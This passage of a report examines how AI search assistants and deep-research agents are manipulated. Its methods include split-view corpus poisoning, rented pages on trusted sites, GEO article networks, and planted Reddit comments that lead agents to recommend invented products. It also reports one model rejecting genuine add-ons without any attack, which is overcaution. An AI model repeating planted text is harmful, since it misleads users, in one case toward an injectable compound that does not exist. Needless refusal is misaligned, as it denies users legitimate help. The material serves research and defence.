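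Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. Corpus builders can get much of the benefit of a delay without Wikipedia's help, because the edit history is public. They can wait a few days after a snapshot, then undo in their own copy any edit that editors have since reverted. This takes some extra processing and makes the text slightly less current.

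### Corpora that ship their text

Split-view poisoning doesn't work on Common Crawl's archive, which stores the pages themselves, or on corpora such as FineWeb2, which distribute the extracted text. If the weedkiller manufacturer buys the gardening club's domain in October, the August crawl still contains the club's own pages. The manufacturer has to wait for a later crawl to pick up its replacement pages.

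Hashes can't protect that later crawl, because they only confirm that a user's copy matches the archive, and the archive may contain false content. Carlini and colleagues point out that the web has no trusted original version to compare a crawl with, and no editor who reverts bad changes. They suggest that a builder could accept only claims that appear on many different sites, which would force an attacker to control more sites.

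A lapsed domain is currently worth little more than a new one to someone who wants to get a few pages into a corpus, because crawl budgets and quality filters give little weight to its old reputation. Lapsed domains would be worth more if corpus builders began to use trust scores, because anyone who bought one with good links would also get its score.

Builders who use such scores should therefore reset them when a domain changes hands. They could look for domains that disappear from the internet's address system and later return. At 500 lookups a second, the limit Carlini and colleagues set themselves, checking all 33.1 million domains in the August 2026 crawl would take about 18 hours. The check would miss domains that someone re-registers between two rounds, and would flag some whose honest owners paid late. The researchers found two such domains, which had lapsed briefly and still belonged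 to the same people. Comparing old and new pages would clear most of these domains, since a late payment doesn't change a site's content.

### The dispute over rented pages in Europe

Renting out part of a newspaper's site is a normal business, while few people publicly defend buying a defunct school's domain for a casino. Google's penalties for such rentals soon became an antitrust matter. Search Engine Land's *Google sending manual actions for site reputation abuse in Germany* reported that Google had extended its manual actions to Italy, Spain and France, then to Germany. In April 2025 the German media company ActMeraki complained to the European Commission that Google's policy penalized legitimate websites, according to Profit's *German media group accuses Google of unfair search ranking penalties* (2025).

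In EPC's *European Press Publishers Call for EC Measures Against Google's "Site Reputation Abuse"*, the publishers' associations objected that Google penalized sites for working with outside providers, regardless of how good the content was or how closely the publisher supervised it. They reported sharp falls in rankings and warned that freelance journalism could become invisible, but gave no traffic figures. Money was a large part of the dispute, since sponsored articles and affiliate pages are among publishers' few growing sources of income, according to Rijo.

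The Commission opened proceedings on 13 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places special duties on the largest online platforms, including a duty to rank other companies' websites on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025) reports the Commission's view that the policy seemed to affect "a common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money. The Commission stressed that it hadn't yet found a violation. It can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover if it finds one.

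Google replied the same day in *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam*, arguing that a payday lender who rents a page on a respected site deceives readers and ranking systems and pushes down smaller sites that rely on their own work to compete. Google added that a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy reasonable and consistently applied.

Both sides can be right about the same page, because a newspaper's coupon section may help readers and be properly labelled, yet still attract most of its visitors through the newspaper's name. Google's rule depends on why the page is on the site, while the publishers wanted Google to judge the page by its quality.

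Google offered to change its spam policy in May 2026, according to Singh's *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine*. In July the European Commission fined Google €460 million in a separate Digital Markets Act case for favouring its own services in search, according to *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). On 28 August, Google announced in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that from 30 August manual actions under the policy would no longer affect results for users in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Manual actions still affect results for users elsewhere.

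Google has changed its spam policy in the EU but hasn't repealed it, although Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* quotes a Commission spokesman welcoming "the repeal of this policy". For users in the EEA, Google may still treat a rented section as separate from the rest of the site and rank it on its own merits. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* notes that the change covers only manual demotions, while automated systems do most of the ranking.

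ITIF, a US think tank that opposes the DMA, warns in *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* that low-quality pages could now benefit more easily from a trusted site's ranking. The risk is real because the separation isn't automatic and, as Google explains, a separated section doesn't lose the main site's ranking signals at once. A payday lender that rents a page for a month might be gone before the page loses those signals.

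In principle, though, ranking the section separately is the better remedy. Like Penguin since 2016, it removes the borrowed advantage without penalizing the page. Google now applies different remedies inside and outside the EEA, so anyone could run the same searches in both to see how much spam the manual actions were stopping.

### Judging the section and the author

AI search assistants tend to favour high-ranking domains, so anyone who wants to influence their answers has a reason to rent a page on one. Suppose a weedkiller manufacturer pays a gardening magazine to publish its claim that the product is safe. An assistant may repeat the claim and cite the magazine without mentioning that the page is labelled "sponsored". Assistants therefore need to judge the section of the site and the author as well as the domain.

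Google wrote its review criteria for people to apply, but software could check several of them. An assistant could search for a distinctive sentence to see whether the same article appears on other sites, check whether the magazine's home page leads to the section, and look for a named author with other published work. Design is harder to judge once a program has reduced the page to text. Searching for a sentence from each page would add twenty searches to an answer that draws on twenty pages, so an operator might run that check only for questions where somebody has a product to sell.

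Even a perfect version of Google's policy would leave gaps. The policy exempts press release services, forums and comment sections because readers expect those sites to publish other people's writing. The US$80 press release that led Google's AI Overviews to describe a book as a "bestseller" probably didn't break this rule, though Google's wider ban on manipulating AI answers might cover it. An assistant would have to recognize that a press release is the author's own advertising, even when it appears on a reputable site.

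Publishers could make the same complaint about an assistant that downgrades sponsored sections. Google is the most exposed, because the DMA already covers its search engine and its AI answers use the same index. Smaller companies can drop a source without the same duty to be fair, at least for now. *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* (Pingen, 2025) reports that the Commission received more than 450 submissions for its first review of the law, and that several asked it to extend the rules further into AI.

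Explaining a spam rule is fairer to publishers, but it also makes the rule easier to evade. Google kept Panda's formula secret, but it has now published the factors its reviewers consider under the site reputation policy, and it gives publishers in the EEA more detailed reasons for its decisions. Honest publishers can use this information to fix a section or appeal, but spammers can use it to decide what to request from a host, such as a byline, the house typeface and a link from the home page. Those extras would probably raise the price of a placement, and some hosts would refuse to put their editors' names on a payday loan page.

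## A thousand spam pages tested on nine AI search systems

A spam page that ranks well on Google may still not appear in an AI search system's answer, because the system writes its own search queries and chooses which pages to cite. Chen and colleagues tested nine of these systems on 1,000 spam pages that had fooled Google. The systems blocked 99.78% of the attacks, but most of the blocking had little to do with recognizing spam.

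### The benchmark

To find the pages, the researchers ran 11,800 keywords through Google and saved the top 50 results for each. About a fifth of the keywords were terms for illegal or prohibited content, and the rest were popular searches from Google Trends. The researchers then used classifiers modelled on earlier research to detect five tactics. Semantic confusion mixes an illicit promotion into copied legitimate text. Redirection exploits a flaw in a respected site to forward visitors to the spammer's site. Cloaking shows crawlers a different page from the one people see. The other two tactics were keyword stuffing and link farms.

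The classifiers found 1,602 cases of a spam page ranking for one of the keywords. Chen and colleagues kept 200 for each tactic and called the collection SEO-Bench. They sent each query three times to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Komo and five open-source systems, and recorded the stage at which each attack failed. The system might not search, might search without finding the spam page, or might find the page and not cite it. Each percentage below is a share of the attacks that reached that stage.

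| Tactic | No search | Page not retrieved | Page not cited | Blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic confusion | 24.0% | 95.4% | 88.0% | 99.58% |
| Redirection | 11.7% | 99.5% | 90.0% | 99.96% |
| Cloaking | 19.8% | 97.6% | 91.7% | 99.84% |
| Keyword stuffing | 9.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Link farms | 13.3% | 98.7% | 79.2% | 99.77% |
| All five | 15.7% | 98.2% | 85.2% | 99.78% |

The overall figure comes from multiplying the shares that got through: 0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148 is about 0.22%. (For link farms, the paper prints 99.96%, but its own stage rates give 99.77%.)

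The rates for individual systems imply about 25 successes in 9,000 page-system pairs, with Komo accounting for about 16 and Perplexity for six. With so few successes, comparisons between tactics are unreliable. Semantic confusion did best, and Komo cited about nine of the 200 pages tested for that tactic. But the classifier for semantic confusion was also the least precise. The researchers checked 100 pages it had flagged and found 23 false alarms, so some of the successes may have been harmless pages.

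The queries also differed by type of spam. The researchers used the illegal terms to find semantic confusion, redirection and cloaking, and the popular searches to find the other two types. ChatGPT declined to search for 92.5% of the semantic confusion queries and 61.5% of the link farm queries, but these refusals may have depended more on the words in the query than on anything on the page.

### Why so few pages got through

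Every page in SEO-Bench ranked on Google for one exact query. Most of those pages would not appear in another search engine's results, or in results for a differently worded query, even if they weren't spam.

For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) put 11,500 queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. On average, 18% of the sources that either Google Search or AI Overviews returned for a query appeared in both lists. If the lists were equally long, about 30% of each would also be in the other. By SEO-Bench's standard, AI Overviews therefore "blocked" about 70% of the pages on Google's first page of results. Google and Bing had even less in common. The SEO-Bench pages could rank as low as 50th, so they probably started with a lower chance of appearing than pages on Google's first page.

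The 98.2% blocked at retrieval therefore isn't a detection rate. Measuring detection would require a control group of legitimate pages that ranked in the same positions on Google, to see how much worse the spam did.

Rewriting the query had a similar effect. Chen and colleagues ran rewritten queries from five of the systems on Google, and 98.16% no longer returned the spam page. Even when a rewrite changed less than a tenth of the text, under 10% of the queries still returned the page, and when it changed more than half, about 0.5% did. Among rewrites that kept nearly the same meaning but changed 20–50% of the text, only 1.5% returned the page.

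Query rewriting is an accidental defence, since developers use it to get better results, not to avoid spam. It requires nothing extra, but its effect is probably smaller than the experiment suggests, because the paper doesn't report running the original queries again for comparison. Some of the pages may have already dropped out of Google, as spam sites often did in the study by Bevendorff and colleagues.

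Ordinary results change much less after small edits to the query. Grossman and colleagues changed "what is" to "what's", abbreviated words, and added or removed question marks. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, two runs of the same query on Google scored 0.86, and an original query and its edited version scored 0.74. Either the spam pages depended unusually heavily on exact wording, or many of them were already gone. Rewriting queries would do little against a weedkiller manufacturer whose normal article about weedkillers could rank for dozens of phrasings.

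ChatGPT's perfect record came mostly from not searching, which blocked 75.8% of the attacks. In 30.6% of those cases, it refused for safety reasons. In the other 69.4%, which amount to more than half of all the attacks, it misread the query as a statement instead of a request to look something up, so the user got no honest pages either. ChatGPT searched for roughly 240 of the queries and cited none of the spam, but a sample of that size can't rule out the attacks having a success rate of about 1%.

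Chen and colleagues also used old models, gpt-4o-mini and gemini-1.5, and gpt-4o-mini wrote the answers for the open-source systems too. The rates for individual products are therefore a poor guide to the assistants people use now.

The results do support the narrower conclusion that pages that have gamed Google for one phrase will rarely appear in AI answers, whatever the reason. There is also some evidence of filtering at the last stage, after a system has retrieved a page, when neither the index nor the wording can explain its absence. In a separate measurement with illegal queries, illicit sites made up an average of 4.9% of the links that systems retrieved but only 0.9% of those they cited. However, developers train models to avoid pornography and illegal drugs, and that training gives no reason to exclude an article about a harmless topic such as lawn care.

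### Pages built for AI search

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues built 450 small websites, each promoting a different invented brand of the same kind of product. The sites were of nine types, with 50 of each. One type was a plain page, another used semantic confusion, and the other seven used tactics tailored to AI search. In one of these tactics, the researchers had a model guess how an assistant might rewrite a question and put those guesses in the text. In another, they halved the length of the paragraphs.

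They then asked each system for a recommendation ten times and counted how often each type of site appeared. The table covers five of the nine types and shows each one's share of all the appearances among the pages a system retrieved. If the tactics made no difference, each type's share would be about 11%.

| System | Plain page | Semantic confusion | Likely rewritten queries | Extra subheadings | Short paragraphs |
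|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7% | 0% | 20% | 6% | 28% |
| Komo | 8% | 0% | 24% | 1% | 30% |
| Open WebUI | 9% | 3% | 27% | 12% | 29% |
| Khoj | 12% | 3% | 16% | 27% | 17% |
| Storm | 14% | 1% | 24% | 16% | 10% |
| Perplexica | 20% | 0% | 8% | 8% | 46% |
| GPT Researcher | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% | 65% |

Pages with short paragraphs did best on five of the seven systems, and pages matching the likely rewritten queries beat the plain page on six. Semantic confusion, the most successful of the old tactics in the first experiment, did worse than the plain page on every system except GPT Researcher, which retrieved neither. ChatGPT and Gemini are missing because they didn't open any of the test sites.

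The researchers prompted each system to search only their own domain and recommend only what it found there, so the test sites competed with one another and never with real pages. This kept fake brands away from the public, but a share of 28% therefore doesn't mean that 28% of the attacks worked, and the test didn't measure how often such a page would beat an honest one. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* overstates the result when it says that these tactics double the rate at which manipulated content reaches answers.

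The counts are small as well. Perplexity's shares in the final answers are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests only eight appearances in total, including three for short paragraphs and two for rewritten queries. Because the researchers repeated the same question, a single page that got through by chance could account for several of them.

Still, the preference for easy text fits what assistants cite on the open web. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared samples of pages from assistants and ordinary search engines, and found that the assistants' pages were easier to read by about three and a half school grades. A defender can't do much with this, because penalizing short paragraphs would also hurt honest authors who write well.

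### The preference for well-known domains

Chen and colleagues found that most assistants favoured high-ranking domains. ChatGPT's share of links to such domains was nearly 50% higher than Google's.

Larger studies confirm this for ChatGPT but not for most other assistants. Zhang, Ye and colleagues looked up the cited domains in Tranco, a public ranking of websites in which a lower number means a more popular site. The median rank was 713 for ChatGPT and 746 for Google Search, but 1,362 for Perplexity, 1,809 for Google's AI Mode, and more than 3,800 for both Gemini and Copilot. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) also found that most AI search systems cited less popular sites than Google's ordinary results did. In Grossman and colleagues' queries, the first source came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites 53% of the time in Google Search, 40% in AI Overviews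 and 33% in Gemini.

Publishers are partly responsible for Gemini's low figure. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and the New York Times. All of them block Google-Extended, the crawler setting that lets a site keep its content out of Gemini. When reputable sites opt out, an assistant must answer from the sites that remain. The weedkiller manufacturer's own website may therefore have a better chance with Gemini than on Google's first page. A rented page on a famous site is probably more effective with ChatGPT.

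### Filtering inherited from the search engine

An assistant that searches through Google or Bing benefits from their spam filtering. SEO-Bench can't measure this benefit, because it contains only pages that had already passed Google's filters. The researchers found its 1,602 cases among at most 590,000 search results, a rate of about 0.3%, even though a fifth of the keywords were ones that attract spammers. The classifiers look for only five tactics and miss some cases, but the rate is so low that Google had probably removed or buried most of the spam before it could reach an assistant.

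Zhang, Ye and colleagues provide better evidence. In mid-2025 they ran 55,936 queries on six assistants and on Google and Bing, and counted a domain as malicious if at least two security companies had flagged it. Malicious domains made up 0.23% of the domains returned by Google, 0.42% of those from Bing, and between 0.23% and 0.34% of those from each assistant. On everyday queries, then, the assistants returned malicious domains about as often as the search engines did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they block 99.78% of what gets past Google. When several systems returned malicious domains for the same query, they tended to return the same ones, as one would expect if they draw on the same few indexes.

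An assistant cites fewer pages, 4.3 on average compared with 10.3 search results, so a similar rate of malicious domains should mean fewer bad links per answer. But "malicious" here means phishing or malware, so a dishonest product review wouldn't count.

The filtering an assistant inherits can also improve without any work by its developer. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a drop in citations of lists in which a company ranks itself first. It also reports that 83% of the AI answers that used such a list left out the company that wrote it, so a citation often did not benefit the spammer.

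### Tests on newer assistants

Netcraft, a security company, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in June 2026 how to log in to the websites of large banks and shops. About 1.7% of the 2,905 answers contained a malicious link. In one, Copilot's first link was a fake Wells Fargo login page. Netcraft didn't choose the pages by their Google ranking, so this test avoids the main flaw of SEO-Bench. That rate is high when the user is about to type a password, although phishers also try hardest on login questions.

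In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), a separate group, Chen, Ren and colleagues, skipped retrieval by replacing up to three of the ten search results with planted pages. They then checked whether the model recommended the planted product. Across 13 models, the success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. With Gemini 3 Flash, one planted source worked 39% of the time and three seemingly independent ones worked 77% of the time. Repeating the same source or placing it higher in the results didn't help.

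GPT-5.4-mini let through only 0.8%, apparently because it searched little and relied on what it already knew. This approach failed for products too new for it to know about. When the researchers invented add-ons for AI agents, it recommended the fakes in 17 of 18 tests. Claude recommended none of the fakes, but in eight of ten tests without any attack, it rejected genuine add-ons for OpenClaw, an agent program.

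The most realistic test is *GEOHunter* (2026), in which Tang, Wang and colleagues paid a Chinese GEO vendor to promote a fictitious company. They used the accounts that published the articles to find others in the same network, identifying 3,755 accounts on three content platforms. The 1,985 they analysed had published about 466,000 promotional articles. A growing share of these were "best brand" lists whose titles match the questions buyers ask. In October 2026 the researchers put such questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Baidu's Wenxin.

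The network's accounts published 4.5% of the pages that the assistants cited. Adding copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%, and adding every page that names the client raises it to 20%, though the last figure includes honest coverage. The network wrote 18% of the pages that Wenxin cited, the highest share of any assistant. ChatGPT cited none of the network's own pages or recognizable copies of them. In a second set of questions, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68% of the time.

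The articles may not account for all of that 52%, because some clients have a genuine reputation, and clients who published more weren't named more often. Reputation is a less plausible explanation for the citations, because the network's typical account on the video platform Bilibili has nine followers and no reputation of its own. Assistants cite the network's articles because they already read the platforms where the articles appear. Baidu's Wenxin took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu also owns.

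These articles are readable, on topic, visible to everyone and published on established sites, so none of the old tactics in SEO-Bench would describe them. Tang and colleagues could recognize the network only by comparing accounts. The accounts posted about the same obscure brands in the same weeks and copied headlines from one platform to another, often within an hour. An assistant that reads each article separately would see several sources that agree.

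## Planted Reddit comments and deep-research agents

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, stopped allowing separate posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Members can now discuss both topics only in weekly threads, TechSpot reported. Peptides range from approved drugs such as insulin to injectable compounds that nobody has formally tested in humans. The moderators explained that "companies are using us for AEO" (answer engine optimization, another name for GEO), according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

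PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) relays one moderator's description of the method. An agency works out which kinds of thread language models favour, then posts a broad question such as "Is all the hype around Vitamin D actually worth it?" Many members have an opinion, so the thread fills with genuine replies, and the agency slips in its client's name among them. The accounts look normal because the agencies "warm them up" with posts on unrelated subjects. Some belong to real people whom the brands pay.

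A moderator gave another example in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. A user asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from a health app. After people replied, the user edited the post to add a link to the app, supposedly because others kept asking. The moderator believes the app's makers wrote the post.

The moderators could see the spam, but not whether it changed what chatbots told people. Measuring that takes an experiment.

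### Why the same threads keep coming up

A deep-research agent is an AI search assistant that runs many searches for one question and writes a long report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech measured how much these agents rely on user-generated content (UGC), meaning text that people can add to sites they don't own. They gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, brunch in Detroit and cancelling an internet contract. They counted a page as recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions on the same topic.

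| Agent | Pages retrieved per question | UGC share | Recurring UGC pages | Topics with a recurring UGC page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 28.4 | 18.7% | 163 | 11 of 11 |
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 16.7% | 54 | 10 of 11 |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 23.4% | 40 | 10 of 11 |

Reddit supplied 54–71% of the UGC pages, and YouTube and Facebook supplied most of the rest.

An attacker can't know an agent's queries in advance, because the agent writes them as it works and they differ between runs. But all three agents search Google, and a long thread about cancelling Comcast's Xfinity service probably describes the problem in enough ways to rank for most of those queries. STORM retrieved 48 recurring pages of user-generated content on that topic but only one on weight-loss supplements, where the researchers suspect official health sites dominate the results.

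Most of the SEO-Bench spam pages disappeared from the results when an assistant reworded the query, but rewording does little against a comment on a page that ranks for nearly every wording. A single comment can also reach more than one agent, since 37 of the 54 pages that recurred in Co-STORM also recurred in STORM.

The researchers picked topics where they expected a lot of UGC and where manipulation could do harm, so these figures don't describe questions in general. The 176 questions are also 16 basic questions with ten rewordings of each, so the same pages are more likely to recur. For example, OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 product comparison questions, which all asked whether a particular Roomba was better than a particular Dyson. An attacker can still benefit from this overlap, because customers also ask the same thing in different words.

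### Thirteen words on one page

An attacker would first run some likely questions, note which editable page comes up most often, and add a short recommendation to it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov simulated the last step without posting anything on a live site. They put a program between each agent and the search engine. The program added about 13 words promoting an invented product to the chosen page's excerpt, but only when that page appeared in the results.

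In one test, the added sentence recommended an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, for Mexican food near Austin. Co-STORM's report then listed Sol Azteca among real restaurants, described it as "highly recommended", and cited the Reddit thread.

The researchers recorded whether each agent retrieved the planted text (exposure), cited the page (citation) and named the invented product (mention). No report named the product without exposure, so:

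mention rate = exposure rate × mention rate among exposed reports

For Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 31%.

| Agent | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention among exposed reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The invented product appeared in 22–37% of all reports. The study's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but that range comes from the last column.

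Co-STORM always cited the page because it saves every excerpt it retrieves. OmniThink often dropped the planted text because it cuts its sources into chunks and uses only the three most relevant ones for each section of a report.

The results also depended on what was being promoted. When STORM retrieved the planted text about an invented roadside assistance company, it recommended the company every time, but it never recommended an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that language models are more likely to discount claims about unknown cryptocurrencies. The manufacturer's weedkiller would probably fare more like the roadside company, since brand names come up naturally in lawn-care threads.

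### From an excerpt to a whole thread

The 13-word test assumes that the planted sentence appears in the search engine's excerpt, which is typically about 25 words long. The agents depend on these excerpts because Reddit blocks them from opening its pages. A real attacker can't choose the excerpt, and a new comment at the bottom of a long thread may never appear in it. When the sentence does appear, it makes up about a third of what the agent reads from that page.

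A second test avoided this assumption. The researchers gave the agents full Reddit threads from an archive and added about 130 words of promotion at the end, the worst position for an attacker. The threads were typically about 1,000 words long, and the promotion made up 0.5–3.9% of everything the agents retrieved. The table compares mention rates in this test and the excerpt test. The researchers targeted three pages per topic in both tests.

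| Agent | All reports, excerpt | All reports, full thread | Exposed reports, excerpt | Exposed reports, full thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 40.9% | 18.8% | 61.9% | 52.5% |
| STORM | 45.8% | 30.7% | 52.4% | 40.6% |
| OmniThink | 32.8% | 18.3% | 41.7% | 29.7% |

Among reports exposed to the planted text, a thousand words of other people's opinions reduced its effect by only 9 to 12 percentage points. Much of the drop across all reports occurred because fewer reports were exposed.

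All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. Chen, Ren and colleagues found that newer models vary widely in how easily planted pages mislead them. The Cornell Tech study is therefore better evidence about which pages agents retrieve than about how often a planted comment would mislead a current model.

The researchers later ran a test closer to the r/biohackers case. They gave Co-STORM 460 questions from Reddit forums about supplements, peptides and biohacking, all concerning compounds with little good evidence behind them. In the planted excerpt, a supposed user said they had been disappointed by the compound in question and had switched to another one, which didn't exist. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 99 questions (21.5%) and named the invented compound in 46 reports (10%).

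Exposure was much lower than the 60.6% in the main test because these questions were more varied. Once Co-STORM retrieved the text, it named the product 46.5% of the time, almost as often as before. In the published example, the planted comment also names the compound the user asked about, so a real seller might need a separate comment for each rival compound. Even so, a one-in-ten chance of recommending a nonexistent substance is alarming when people might inject it.

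### Gemini and OpenAI

Attacking commercial agents would have meant putting false recommendations on the public web, so the researchers instead asked two of them the same 176 questions and examined their citations. UGC made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research (623 of 5,157) but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research (3 of 748). Gemini cited at least one recurring UGC page on every topic, and it cited one video, about cancelling Xfinity, 19 times.

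An attacker planting one comment would therefore have a better chance with Gemini. However, an agent can repeat a page's claim without citing the page. OpenAI's agent might rarely retrieve user-generated content, reject it after reading it, or just not cite it. Its reports averaged about four citations, compared with 29 for Gemini's.

These shares can also change suddenly. Reddit averaged 3.83% of ChatGPT Search citations from 18 July to 7 August 2026 but only 0.52% from 14 to 17 August, according to data from the tracking company Promptwatch reported in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Promptwatch warned that a fault in its data collection could explain some of the drop, but Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026) reports a similar fall of 88.9%. Promptwatch also found that Reddit citations fell over the same period by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in its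 AI Mode.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the reason. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, note that the decline began on the day ChatGPT changed how it splits a question into searches, and that Reddit's share had already fallen from about 10% to 2% in September 2025. They object that such decisions change the answers hundreds of millions of people get, and that those people have no way of noticing. If the change was deliberate, it probably kept more planted comments out of ChatGPT's answers than any filter did, but it would have removed honest advice at the same rate.

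### Filters that read the text

A common defence against poisoned documents is to reject text with high perplexity. Attackers sometimes use software to find strings of words that manipulate a model, and these strings tend to be gibberish with high perplexity. Planted comments are different because a language model writes them to be persuasive.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov compared 300 excerpts containing planted text with 300 real ones of the same length. The planted ones had lower perplexity on average, because people on Reddit write less smoothly than a chatbot. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore reject more real comments than planted ones.

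Reversing the filter wouldn't help much. Given a random pair of one planted and one real excerpt, the best of the three methods tested would pick out the planted one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores follow roughly bell-shaped curves, a filter strict enough to catch half of the planted excerpts would also reject about 31% of the real ones. If one excerpt in a hundred were planted, only about 1.6% of the excerpts this filter rejected would be planted.

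The researchers also tried to detect the attack in the finished report. They used two measures of similarity to compare each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. These pairs were more alike than pairs of clean reports on the same topic, which isn't very surprising because the clean pairs answered different questions. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer comparison. Even then, the method would be unlikely to work, because one added recommendation barely changes a long report. An operator also wouldn't normally have a clean report to compare with.

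A language model could also judge each excerpt before the agent uses it. Screening only UGC would add 1.4 to 5.3 model calls per question, or 7–11% more than the agents already make. Screening every page would add 33–61%. The increase in computing may be smaller than the increase in calls, because judging 25 words takes less computing than writing a section of a report.

The researchers calculated the cost of this defence but didn't report how well it works. It may work poorly because the screening model is given only a short recommendation, and people often recommend restaurants on Reddit. Zhang told 404 Media that it is hard to distinguish planted text from a real user's comment by its content alone. Training a small classifier would make each check cheaper, but it would need a labelled collection of planted and honest comments, which doesn't yet exist. Comparing passages with one another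 could help when checking them individually fails.

### Leaving out forums

An agent that ignores sites with user-generated content can't repeat a comment planted on one. The researchers tested this defense by blocking eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, in Co-STORM. The agent didn't look for replacements, so it used an average of 10.2 pages per question, down from 12.5, and its reports became about 6% shorter.

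The measured quality of the reports fell very little. A language model graded them from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of source diversity also fell slightly, from 0.604 to 0.585.

The researchers doubt that these measurements show what was lost. They think the grades mainly reflect how well GPT-4o-mini combines whatever it reads, and that the variety measure misses much of what makes forum posts distinctive, such as informal language and personal experience. They also tested only one agent, and OmniThink, which retrieves about six pages per question, might be affected more.

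Their argument is reasonable. A report on cancelling Xfinity could read just as well without advice from people who had recently done it, and the grader wasn't checking whether the advice worked. But the study's abstract states as a finding that blocking UGC "degrades the quality of generated reports", and a drop of 0.04 points is weak support for that. To settle this, someone would have to give people both kinds of report and see which helped them more.

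Blocking also misses comment sections on other sites, small forums and rented pages. A more selective rule might keep most of the benefit. For example, an agent could use Reddit to learn how people cancelled a contract, but refuse to recommend a product or business that it found only in a forum comment. This rule would have kept Sol Azteca out of the report, but it would also exclude a real restaurant that only locals know about.

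### How search engines handled forums

The nofollow attribute let search engines remove the ranking benefit of spam links in comments while still indexing the forum. An AI assistant has no equivalent defense, because the manipulation is in the comment text that it uses to answer.

Google later gave forums more prominence. According to PPC Land, one analysis from late 2024 found Reddit in the results for 97.5% of product review searches. This prominence attracted spammers before AI answers became their main target. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes ReplyGuy, a tool that finds suitable Reddit conversations and posts replies mentioning a customer's product.

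If a weedkiller manufacturer plants a comment in a lawn-care thread, the next comment may call it an ad. Someone who opens the thread from Google's results can see that reply, but an agent that receives only a short excerpt can't.

Google's rules against manipulating AI answers don't solve this either. Google can demote a spammer's own site, but it can hardly demote Reddit over one comment, and it can't suspend the spammer's Reddit account. It depends on Reddit to find and delete the comment.

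### Who pays for moderation

Volunteer community moderators made more than 52% of all removals on Reddit in the second half of 2025, while the site's automated systems caught about 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in early 2026, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Reddit also revokes almost two million fake votes a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Revoking fake votes helps against planted comments too, because votes can move a comment to the top of a thread, where an agent is more likely to read it.

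Reddit can detect crude campaigns. *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) describes how the marketing software company Otterly.AI built four Reddit communities, posted nearly identical threads in all of them, and used bots to add votes and replies. Reddit banned all four communities around 22 June. The company's chart shows AI citations of the deleted threads falling gradually and stopping only around 8 August, when ChatGPT began to cite Reddit less. This is one vendor's account, and some of its citation totals contradict each other, but it suggests that assistants can keep citing a page for weeks after moderators remove it.

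Marketers plan for removals. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM gets brands into AI answers, told Bloomberg that some of its posts appeared in ChatGPT within a day. When posts are deleted, Ahmed keeps posting so that there is always something new to cite. Each replacement takes the agency a few minutes, and a moderator then has to find it and decide whether it is genuine.

Broad rules can save moderators time, but they also restrict honest members. The r/biohackers ban affects people with sincere questions about peptides, and one moderator worried about punishing users who had done nothing wrong. Neither the moderators nor these members receive anything from Reddit's licensing deals with Google and OpenAI, which are reportedly worth $60 million to $70 million each.

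Triedman told 404 Media that language models "export their trust" to the moderators of sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Both Triedman and Zhang thought those sites shouldn't have to solve the problem alone, and Zhang thought the responsibility lay more with the AI companies.

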